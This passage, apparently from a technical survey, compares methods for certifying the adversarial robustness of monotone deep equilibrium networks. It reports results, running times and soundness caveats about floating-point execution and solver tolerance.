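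| Neurons | ε | Survive attack | Certified by SemiSDP | Certified by CRAFT | SemiSDP, seconds | CRAFT, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 401.5 | 0.97 | 414 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 95 | 88 | 94 | 357.7 | 8.82 | 41 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 36 | 196.4 | 17.19 | 11 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 29 | 5 | 8 | 121.0 | 21.25 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 63.0 | 12.88 | 4.9 |
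| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1,388.1 | 1.40 | 992 |
| 87 | 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 1,186.8 | 2.66 | 446 |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 | 599.9 | 15.75 | 38 |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 5 | 387.6 | 14.53 | 27 |
| 87 | 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 214.5 | 9.75 | 22 |

CRAFT is faster in all ten rows and never certifies fewer images. The abstract gives a speed advantage of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio of running times exceeds 100 in only three rows, and its median is about 32. For ε = 0.01, the text describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but the measured times give factors of 414 and 992.

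The abstract also reports 25 percent higher certified accuracy, which matches the result for the 87-neuron network at ε = 0.05. On the smaller network at the same radius, CRAFT certifies twice as many images as SemiSDP. The two methods certify the same number of images in four rows, and in two of these neither method certifies any.

CRAFT's speed advantage shrinks at larger radii partly because it needs more computation. At ε = 0.01 most proofs succeed almost immediately, whereas harder images need many tightening steps and often slope optimisation. SemiSDP gets faster as ε grows, possibly because it stops working on an image at the first rival class it cannot rule out. The ratios also reflect hardware, since CRAFT runs on a GPU and SemiSDP's solver runs on a CPU.

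CRAFT and SemiSDP differ most in practice at small perturbations, where CRAFT takes about a second per image and SemiSDP takes 7 to 23 minutes. At ε = 0.07 and above, both methods leave most of the surviving images undecided.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

When a network has few input dimensions, a certifier can split the input space into boxes and cover all of it, not just a small ball. Müller and colleagues did this for a version of the Horizontal Collision Avoidance System, a common test case for verifiers. The inputs are the position and heading of another aircraft relative to one's own. The output is one of five recommendations: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

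The training data came from a large table of recommendations, computed by solving a decision problem for many situations. A monDEQ with 100 hidden neurons learned to reproduce this table in compressed form. CRAFT proved that the network's recommendation is constant within each of many boxes, which together cover 82.8 percent of the relevant input region.

The proof cannot cover 100 percent of the input space with finitely many boxes. A box that crosses the boundary between two recommendations contains inputs with different correct answers, so no sound certifier can prove a single recommendation for it. Smaller boxes would reduce the uncertified area along such boundaries.

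One gap does not fit this explanation. In a slice with headings between −90.5 and −89.5 degrees, Müller and colleagues found a small uncertified pocket inside an area where the network certifiably recommends a strong right turn. They report the pocket as unexpected and do not determine its cause. The network may give a different recommendation somewhere in the pocket, or the enclosure may be too loose there. Running the network on a grid of points in the pocket could reveal a different recommendation, but finding none would not rule one out.

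Even in the certified region, the result proves only that the recommendation is consistent. It does not prove that the recommendation matches the original table or that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision. Those claims need separate proofs, and the collision proof also needs a model of how both aircraft move.

Splitting works here because the input has only three dimensions, so halving each one once gives 8 boxes. Doing the same for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

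### A failed proof is not a counterexample

CRAFT answers "not certified" both when a property is false and when it is true but CRAFT could not prove it, whereas verification competitions distinguish counterexamples from failed proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for an unknown result or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it, which the organisers check by running the network.

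This rule is sensible for other users too, because they can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but to accept a proof they must either trust the certifier or check its calculations independently.

None of the 25 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2025 uses an equilibrium network. The competition asks proposers for networks in ONNX, a standard exchange format. Someone could submit a monDEQ in this format by unrolling its solver to a fixed number of steps, but this would test the output after those steps rather than the fixpoint. The evidence for CRAFT therefore comes mainly from its developers' experiments, not from a neutral comparison.

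### From the exact fixpoint to the program's output

CRAFT's certificates apply to the exact fixpoint. Müller and colleagues argue that this makes them stronger than certificates for one particular solver, since every valid solver converges to the same state. But the program a user runs stops before it reaches the fixpoint, so if the certified class leads by a very small margin, the program's prediction might differ from the certified one.

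For a monDEQ, we can bound this difference. Suppose the program returns a state ẑ with no negative coordinates, and let y = Wẑ + Ux + b. Define a residual e by

eᵢ = yᵢ − ẑᵢ if ẑᵢ > 0,  eᵢ = max(0, yᵢ) if ẑᵢ = 0.

The residual is zero exactly when ẑ is the fixpoint. A general bound in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, applied to ReLU, then gives

‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ ‖e‖/m,

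where m is the strong monotonicity margin. In the one-number network f(x, z) = ReLU(z/2 + x) with x = 1, the margin is 0.5. If the program stops at 1.75, y is 1.875 and the residual is 0.125. The bound is 0.25, which is exactly the distance to the fixpoint 2.

Let d be the difference between the output weights of the correct class and those of a rival. Stopping at ẑ instead of z* reduces the correct class's lead by at most ‖d‖·‖e‖/m. If the program returns an answer only when ‖e‖ ≤ ρ, a certificate with a lead greater than ‖d‖ρ/m therefore also applies to the returned state. In the two-neuron example, the certified lead after one tightening step was 0.0081, ‖d‖ is √2 and m is 5, so the certificate extends to the program if ρ is at most about 0.028.

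CRAFT stops once the lead is positive, so the final lead may be tiny. To certify the program, an implementation can keep tightening until the lead exceeds ‖d‖ρ/m. The program must also test the residual itself, not just the change between successive states, because that change can be small even far from the fixpoint.

This bound applies to any non-negative state, however the program computed it, so it also covers rounding errors inside the solver. Rounding errors in calculating the residual and the final scores still need their own bound.

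Rounding the weights is a different matter, since it changes the equation and moves the fixpoint. If rounding changes W by a matrix E with ‖E‖ < m, the fixpoint moves by at most a fraction

‖E‖/(m − ‖E‖)

of its length. For a 100-neuron MNIST network with m = 0.227, rounding to 8 bits gave ‖E‖ = 0.035, so the bound is 18 percent. Actual shifts were 3 to 10 times smaller than the corresponding bounds in tests on 2,560 images with 6 to 16 bits.

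This shift was not visible in the accuracy, which was 98.22 percent before rounding to 8 bits and 98.24 percent afterwards. The simplest remedy is to run the certifier on the rounded weights that the program will use.

### Floating-point arithmetic

CRAFT's soundness theorem assumes that the network and the certifier both run in exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every operation in both. The slack in an approximate proof might absorb these small errors, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

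Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether certificates for feed-forward networks hold when the networks run in floating-point arithmetic. The certifier was formally verified and computed with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic could not cause a false certificate. Murray still found inputs whose certificates were false for the network's 32-bit execution, with perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no false certificate for any test image on three ordinarily trained networks.

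Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network to amplify its rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a typical network from a trusted source, but a proof in real arithmetic does not rule out this kind of manipulation.

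Some verification methods are sound for floating-point execution. Murray's method adds a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and takes milliseconds per input. Its theory covers feed-forward networks, so a monDEQ would need a similar analysis of the residual test. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier in the 2025 competition that also uses zonotopes, accounts for floating-point errors.

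A deployed network's output depends on the order of operations as well as the number format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounds valid for the real-number network can exclude outputs of the deployed one, and all the verifiers they tested had this weakness. They did not test CRAFT. The problem is easier to handle when the order of operations is fixed, because the analysis can then use the same order and rounding rules as the program.

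Verifying the program code directly would avoid the gap between model and implementation, but it is not yet a practical substitute. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks and that earlier work found many incorrect results in some settings.

### Does the region match the real risk?

A proof for the ball with ε = 0.05 does not cover moving a digit sideways by one pixel, because that can turn a black pixel white, a change 20 times larger than permitted. The same ball also contains many noise patterns that no camera would produce, and certification fails if the network misclassifies even one of them. The usefulness of the result depends on how well the ball represents the input changes that occur in practice.

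Some applications suggest better properties to certify. One competition benchmark uses a network that predicts the remaining life of a mechanical aircraft component. The verifier must prove, among other things, that the prediction moves in the expected direction when sensor readings shift by 5 to 20 percent. CRAFT can in principle handle other input regions and output conditions, but the published experiments test only whether the classification stays constant.

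Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so a score of 36 percent does not mean that a particular new image has a certificate. The user must run the certifier on that image. If the image's correct class is unknown, a certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, and that prediction could be wrong.

### Reporting a certificate

Xie and Alanwar provide a good model for reporting. They specify that their certificates hold for the network in real arithmetic, not for a deployed 32-bit version, and they rechecked most of them with bounds rounded outwards. Applied to the convolutional MNIST network from the 2023 evaluation, a report with this level of detail would contain the following:

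| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Network and convergence guarantee | monDEQ with 648 hidden neurons, trained with m = 20 |
| Input region and property | Each pixel changes by at most 0.05, and the correct class scores highest |
| Sample | First 100 test images, of which 97 are classified correctly |
| Outcomes | 68 certified, 17 with an adversarial example, 12 undecided |
| Attack | Gradient attack on every wrong class, 50 steps, 20 restarts |
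| Kind of guarantee | Deterministic |
| Object of the proof | Exact fixpoint, with no allowance for the solver's tolerance |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers, with no guarantee for floating-point execution |
| Running time | 22.4 seconds per correctly classified image on one TITAN RTX |

Some methods certify robustness only with high probability. One is random smoothing, which *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies to equilibrium networks. A report on such a method should include the probability of error. For a deployed program, the report should also include the exact weights after rounding, the residual at which the solver stops, the number format, and the smallest certified lead for each image, so that a reader can check whether the lead is large enough to cover the program's errors.

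## When another method is the better choice

CRAFT certifies an already trained monDEQ against changes that are limited separately for each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), and it takes seconds per image. Other certifiers are better suited to changes measured in a different norm, networks without a convergence guarantee, or cases where each image must be certified in milliseconds. Semidefinite programming and a short formula for a Lipschitz bound also work on an already trained monDEQ. Most interval methods need a specially trained network, and randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with an averaged version of it.

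### Writing the fixpoint equation as constraints

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, avoid analysing the loop at all. They use the fact that t = ReLU(s) exactly when t(t − s) = 0, t ≥ s and t ≥ 0. A state z is therefore a fixpoint for the input x exactly when every coordinate satisfies

z(z − Wz − Ux − b) = 0,  z ≥ Wz + Ux + b,  z ≥ 0.

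For each rival class, the certifier maximizes the rival's score minus the correct class's score over all inputs in the ball and all states that meet these constraints. If this maximum is negative for every rival, the network is robust on the ball.

The products make the problem non-convex, and solving it exactly is NP-hard in general. Shor's relaxation stacks 1, x and z into one vector q and defines M = qqᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of q. Every constraint is linear in the entries of M, including the input range, which becomes (xᵢ − aᵢ)² ≤ ε² for a pixel with original value aᵢ. A matrix of the form qqᵀ has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every v. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps positive semidefiniteness, which leaves a convex problem called a semidefinite program. Every true pair of input and fixpoint still satisfies the relaxed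 constraints, so the relaxed maximum is at least the true maximum and the certificate remains sound.

The one-number network f(x, z) = ReLU(z/2 + x), with x between 0.9 and 1.1, shows the relaxation at work. Write X, Y and Z for the matrix entries that stand for x², xz and z². The constraints become

Z = 2Y,  z ≥ 2x,  X − 2x + 1 ≤ 0.01,

and semidefiniteness gives x² ≤ X, z² ≤ Z and Y² ≤ XZ. Substituting Y = Z/2 into the last inequality gives Z ≤ 4X. The input constraint gives X ≤ 1.21, so z is at most √4.84 = 2.2. Since z ≥ 2x, it is also at least 1.8. This is the exact range of the fixpoints, and it took no iteration.

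The relaxation is not always exact. For a single ReLU whose input s lies between −1 and 1, it allows the output ½ at s = 0, because the entry that stands for s² can be 1 even when s is 0.

Chen and colleagues tested an 87-neuron monDEQ on the first 100 MNIST test images, using a laptop. Besides the class-by-class bounds, they tried two other semidefinite models. One finds a small ellipsoid containing all the outputs for an image, and the other bounds how fast the output can change anywhere in a large region of inputs.

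| Perturbation | Survive attack | Class-by-class bounds | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 91 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.01 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 24 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 82 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | | 1,350 s per image | 500 s per image | 1,500 s in total |

The tests stopped at 87 neurons because of the solver. For class-by-class bounds, the matrix M has one row for the constant, one per pixel and one per neuron, or 872 rows here. The Lipschitz model needs 1,937. According to Chen and colleagues, their solver could handle matrices with fewer than about 5,000 rows, and each of the nine problems per image already took about 150 seconds. But 87 is not a sharp limit, since the class-by-class matrix would have only 985 rows with 200 neurons. The number of inputs matters more, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values,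 which alone would more than triple the number of rows.

Semidefinite programming is worth the time for a small network when CRAFT leaves an important image undecided, or when the input region is an ℓ2 ball or an ellipsoid. It also applies to ReLU equilibrium networks with several fixpoints, because the constraints describe all of them. For the layer ReLU(2z − x) from earlier, with the same input range, the constraints bound z between 0 and 1.1, which includes both fixpoints of every input. The bounds may be too loose to use, but they hold whichever fixpoint the program finds. Numerical solvers return approximate optima, so a rigorous certificate also requires checking the solver's answer.

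### One constant for all inputs

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed that the fixpoint of a monDEQ is Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm with constant ‖U‖/m. They studied the iterates of the solver, but the uniqueness proof from earlier leads to the same result. If two inputs differ by δ and their fixpoints by d, the ReLU inequality from that proof becomes ‖d‖² ≤ dᵀ(Wd + Uδ). Rearranging and using strong monotonicity gives

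m‖d‖² ≤ dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀUδ ≤ ‖d‖·‖U‖·‖δ‖,

and dividing by m‖d‖ gives the bound.

To certify an image, run the solver once and compute the lead of the correct class over each rival. If v is the difference between their output weights, the lead cannot vanish while ‖δ‖ is below

lead · m / (‖v‖·‖U‖).

For the two-neuron network from earlier, the lead is 0.0385, m is 5, and ‖v‖ and ‖U‖ are both √2. These values give a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.096, and the exact radius is 0.098.

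The bound becomes much weaker when the perturbation is an ℓ∞ ball. If each of n input values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is √n·ε, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n. In the two-neuron example, this reduces the certified radius from 0.096 to 0.068, which is still enough to prove the property at ε = 0.05. For MNIST, √n is √784 = 28, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0036. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55.

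A careless conversion between norms loses even more precision. For their 87-neuron network, Chen and colleagues computed an ℓ2 constant of 4.80 from the formula of Pabbaraju and colleagues. Their ℓ∞ version of the bound is 824, or 172 times as large. Measuring the pixels in the ℓ∞ norm accounts for a factor of 28, and measuring the output weights in that norm as well accounts for the remaining factor of about 6. The semidefinite Lipschitz model reduced the bound from 824 to about 109, so it certified 24 images at radius 0.01, while the formula certified none.

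But the output norm does not have to change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that a lead larger than √2·L·‖δ‖ is enough in the ℓ2 norm, and that this condition is the best possible if only L is known about the network. For the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2. Chen and colleagues divide the input pixel values by 0.3081, so a radius of 0.01 becomes 0.0325. The required lead is then about 53 with the formula's ℓ∞ constant and 7.1 with the semidefinite one. With the ℓ2 constant and the radius multiplied by 28, it is only √2 · 4.80 · 28 · 0.0325, or about 6.2. The simple formula could therefore have certified at least the same 24 images without the 1,900-second optimisation.

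For ℓ2 perturbations of a trained monDEQ, the formula is worth trying first. It needs the norm of one matrix, and each certificate then takes a single run of the solver.

### Training with a chosen Lipschitz constant

The constant of an ordinary monDEQ may be too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* fixes L before training instead. Let G be the output matrix and Λ a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The network is L-Lipschitz from input to output if

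2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − GᵀG/L − ΛUUᵀΛ/L

is positive semidefinite. To see why, weight the ReLU inequality by Λ, which gives

dᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)d ≤ 2dᵀΛUδ ≤ ‖UᵀΛd‖²/L + L‖δ‖².

The condition says that the left side is at least ‖Gd‖²/L + ‖UᵀΛd‖²/L. The terms with UᵀΛd cancel, which leaves ‖Gd‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

The weights have a form that satisfies this condition automatically:

W = I − Ψ(GᵀG/(2L) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2L) + RᵀR + S − Sᵀ + τI),

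with Ψ = Λ⁻¹, a small positive τ, and free matrices R and S. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network without ever violating the bound. In the experiments, robustness to attacks improved significantly with little loss of accuracy, and the certified constants were close to the largest rates of change that attacks found.

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that several Lipschitz-bounded designs, including monDEQs and many feed-forward layers, are special cases of the Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network. Converting them to this form keeps the original Lipschitz constant, whereas an earlier conversion of monDEQs could make it arbitrarily large. A developer can therefore train a network in one of these designs, convert it, and continue training. Havens and colleagues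 report that this improved certified accuracy on classification tasks.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of Lipschitz-bounded layers and describes a narrowing gap between certified and measured robustness. The recent multiscale model of Sato and Iiduka bounds how much one pass of the layer changes with its state. This guarantees convergence, but a robustness certificate would also need a bound on how much the layer changes with the input. If the constants are κ < 1 for the state and β for the input, the fixpoint changes by at most β/(1 − κ) times the change in the input. Borisevich's "certified inference" guarantees the accuracy of a computed equilibrium rather than its robustness.

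### Solving directly for a box

Jafarpour and colleagues work in the ℓ∞ norm from the start. They build an embedded network whose state has twice as many coordinates, a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Let W↑ contain the positive entries of W and its whole diagonal, and let W↓ contain the negative off-diagonal entries. The bounds solve

lower = ReLU(W↑·lower + W↓·upper + lowest value of Ux + b),
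upper = ReLU(W↑·upper + W↓·lower + highest value of Ux + b).

A negative weight to another neuron pairs a lower bound with an upper one, as in ordinary interval arithmetic. The methods differ on the diagonal, where each weight connects a neuron to itself. Ordinary intervals treat that neuron's old and new values as independent, but they are equal at a fixpoint.

For example, for the layer ReLU(x − 4z) with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the embedded equations are lower = ReLU(0.9 − 4·lower) and upper = ReLU(1.1 − 4·upper). Their solutions, 0.18 and 0.22, give the exact range of the fixpoints. Ordinary intervals give lower = ReLU(0.9 − 4·upper) and upper = ReLU(1.1 − 4·lower). Of the three solutions to these equations, only the loose box from 0 to 1.1 has its lower bound below its upper bound.

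The matrix-measure condition from the section on qualifying networks guarantees that the embedded network has exactly one fixpoint, because doubling the state leaves the measure unchanged. The averaged solver from that section finds this fixpoint. With a small enough step, raising a neuron's old value never lowers its new value, so the lower bounds stay below every true state and the upper bounds stay above. The method needs no containment test or expansion, and the box cannot diverge. It takes as much computation as running the original network twice.

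The result is still a box, and on the two-neuron network it is the limit box from the earlier analysis, which cannot prove the property at ε = 0.05. Jafarpour and colleagues recover some precision by subtracting the scores first and then bounding the difference, as CRAFT does.

The test used all 10,000 MNIST test images and a 100-neuron network trained to satisfy the condition. Ordinary intervals took 218 seconds and certified no images at any radius tested. The embedded network took 11 seconds, or about a millisecond per image, and certified more images than an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound, which took 2 seconds. There was still a sizeable gap between its certified results and the attack results, especially for large perturbations.

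For a trained network, computing the matrix measure shows whether this method applies. If it does, trying it before CRAFT takes almost no time. The method does not necessarily apply to a monDEQ.

### Training networks for interval proofs

Training can also make boxes precise. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, Wei and Kolter (2022) designed a monDEQ whose interval bounds are the unique solution of an equilibrium equation. *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) applies a similar approach to a wider range of equilibrium networks. During training, both methods compute a box of outputs for each image and penalise the worst case in it.

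The CerDEQ equations use ordinary intervals, so the diagonal gets no special treatment. A box's radius changes according to |W|, the matrix of absolute values, so the bounds are guaranteed to converge only if ‖|W|‖ < 1, which is stricter than the condition ‖W‖ < 1 for the states alone. Scaling W down to meet this condition worked badly on its own, because many of W's singular values became negligible during training and the layer behaved as if it had fewer channels. Li and colleagues therefore replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each training step, which makes its singular values equal, and then scale it down.

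CerDEQ was compared with feed-forward networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with results averaged over five runs of 200 epochs. CerDEQ classified 49.7 percent of test images correctly and had certificates for 35.0 percent. A seven-layer convolutional network with as many parameters reached 48.3 and 34.4 percent. The best CerDEQ run had certificates for 35.3 percent and classified 37.9 percent correctly under attack, so a perfect certifier could have raised its certified share by at most 2.6 points.

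Training CerDEQ for certification lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Ordinary multiscale equilibrium models exceed 90 percent on CIFAR-10, about 40 points more than CerDEQ. The convolutional network loses a similar amount of accuracy when trained for certificates at this radius, so the equilibrium design is not the main cause. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, CerDEQ reached 26.5 percent accuracy when trained for a radius of 1/255, with 17.8 percent certified. At 8/255, these figures fell to 12.0 and 5.6 percent.

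Li and colleagues attribute CerDEQ's advantage to the stability of its bounds. The width of the output box grew rapidly with each layer in the convolutional network, but converged in CerDEQ as the solver iterated. However, CerDEQ took longer to train, with an epoch on Tiny ImageNet taking up to 877 seconds, compared with 450 for a wide residual network trained with a fast interval method.

The accuracy lost through such training can also vary between runs. For the Mamba models of Xie and Alanwar, the average loss was 9.9 points, but the uncertainty interval ran from a loss of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8. Their first attempt missed four of its five success criteria.

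Interval training makes sense when robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations is required from the start and the application tolerates the loss of accuracy. It does not help with a network that is already in use. Li and colleagues consider the certifiers of Müller and Chen too slow to use inside a training loop, so fast boxes are useful there even when a more precise method checks the finished network.

### Averaging over random noise

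Randomised smoothing makes no use of the network's internal structure. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. This averaged classifier changes slowly even if the original one does not. Suppose the most frequent class has probability p. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance r can reduce this probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps more than half of the probability as long as r is below

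R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The program can only estimate p from samples, so it uses a lower confidence bound on p. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen probability, 99.9 percent in the experiments below. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, so the deployed program must also average over noise when predicting.

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* reduces the computing time of randomised smoothing. Certifying one image takes about 10,000 predictions on noisy copies of it, and each prediction requires a run of the solver. The copies are similar, so their fixpoints are usually close together. The serialised method therefore starts the solver at the state it found for the previous copy and takes only a few steps.

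This shortcut makes the predictions depend on one another, which invalidates the usual confidence bound. If the solver did nothing, for example, all 10,000 predictions would repeat the first one. The method therefore reruns a small random sample of the copies with the full solver. It uses the results to compute an upper confidence bound on how often the full solver contradicts a fast vote for the winning class, then removes that share of the class's votes before calculating the radius.

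The experiments used multiscale equilibrium models trained on noisy images. Each percentage gives the test images that are classified correctly with at least the stated ℓ2 radius:

| Model and solver | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.5), full solver, 30 steps | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.5), serialised, 3 steps | 66% | 45% | 23% | 2.6 |
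| CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.5), serialised, 1 step | 63% | 45% | 22% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet (σ = 1), full solver, 14 steps | 45% | 39% | 33% | 88.3 |
| ImageNet (σ = 1), serialised, 3 steps | 44% | 39% | 33% | 27.5 |

Smoothing is the only method here with published equilibrium-network results on ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs. It needs neither a unique fixpoint nor a convergence proof, so it suits networks that fail the earlier checklist. If different starting states lead the solver to different classes, the reruns will tend to show this and reduce the certified radius.

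Noise also reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model certifies only 67 percent at radius 0, whereas comparable models without noise classify more than 90 percent correctly. ResNet-110, a feed-forward network, reached 65 percent under the same training and evaluation, so this loss of accuracy is also not specific to equilibrium networks.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, smoothing has the same conversion problem as Lipschitz bounds. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 samples and 99.9 percent confidence, smoothing can certify only about 1.6, even when all samples agree. More noise or more samples would raise this limit, but the noise would reduce accuracy further and the samples would take more time.

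### Choosing a method

For an already trained monDEQ and ℓ∞ perturbations, it is reasonable to try the Lipschitz formula first, then the embedded network if the matrix qualifies. CRAFT can then process the remaining images, and semidefinite programming can handle a few important cases if the network is small. All four methods prove the same property of the same classifier, so each image needs only one successful proof. For ℓ2 perturbations, the formula and semidefinite programming are more natural choices than CRAFT, which would have to enclose the ℓ2 ball in a larger shape.

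The sizes and times below describe published experiments on different networks and hardware, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Norm | Network size | Guarantee | Cost of certification | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | ℓ∞ | Tested up to 800 neurons | Certain, for one region | About 1 to 41 s per image on a GPU | No, if the solver provably converges |
| Semidefinite programming | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and others | Tested with 87 neurons | Certain, for one region | About 1,350 s per image on a laptop | No |
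| Lipschitz formula | ℓ2 | Any monDEQ | Certain, one constant for all inputs | One matrix norm, then one solver run per image | No |
| Lipschitz-bounded training | ℓ2 | No limit from the certificate | Certain, constant chosen in advance | One solver run per image | Yes |
| Embedded network | ℓ∞ | Tested with 100 neurons | Certain, for one region | About 1 ms per image | Only if the matrix-measure condition fails |
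| Interval-trained networks | ℓ∞ | Tested on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | Certain, for one region | One run of a network with a doubled state | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 | Tested on ImageNet | 99.9 percent confidence, for the averaged classifier | About 2 to 88 s per image on a GPU | Yes, on noisy images |
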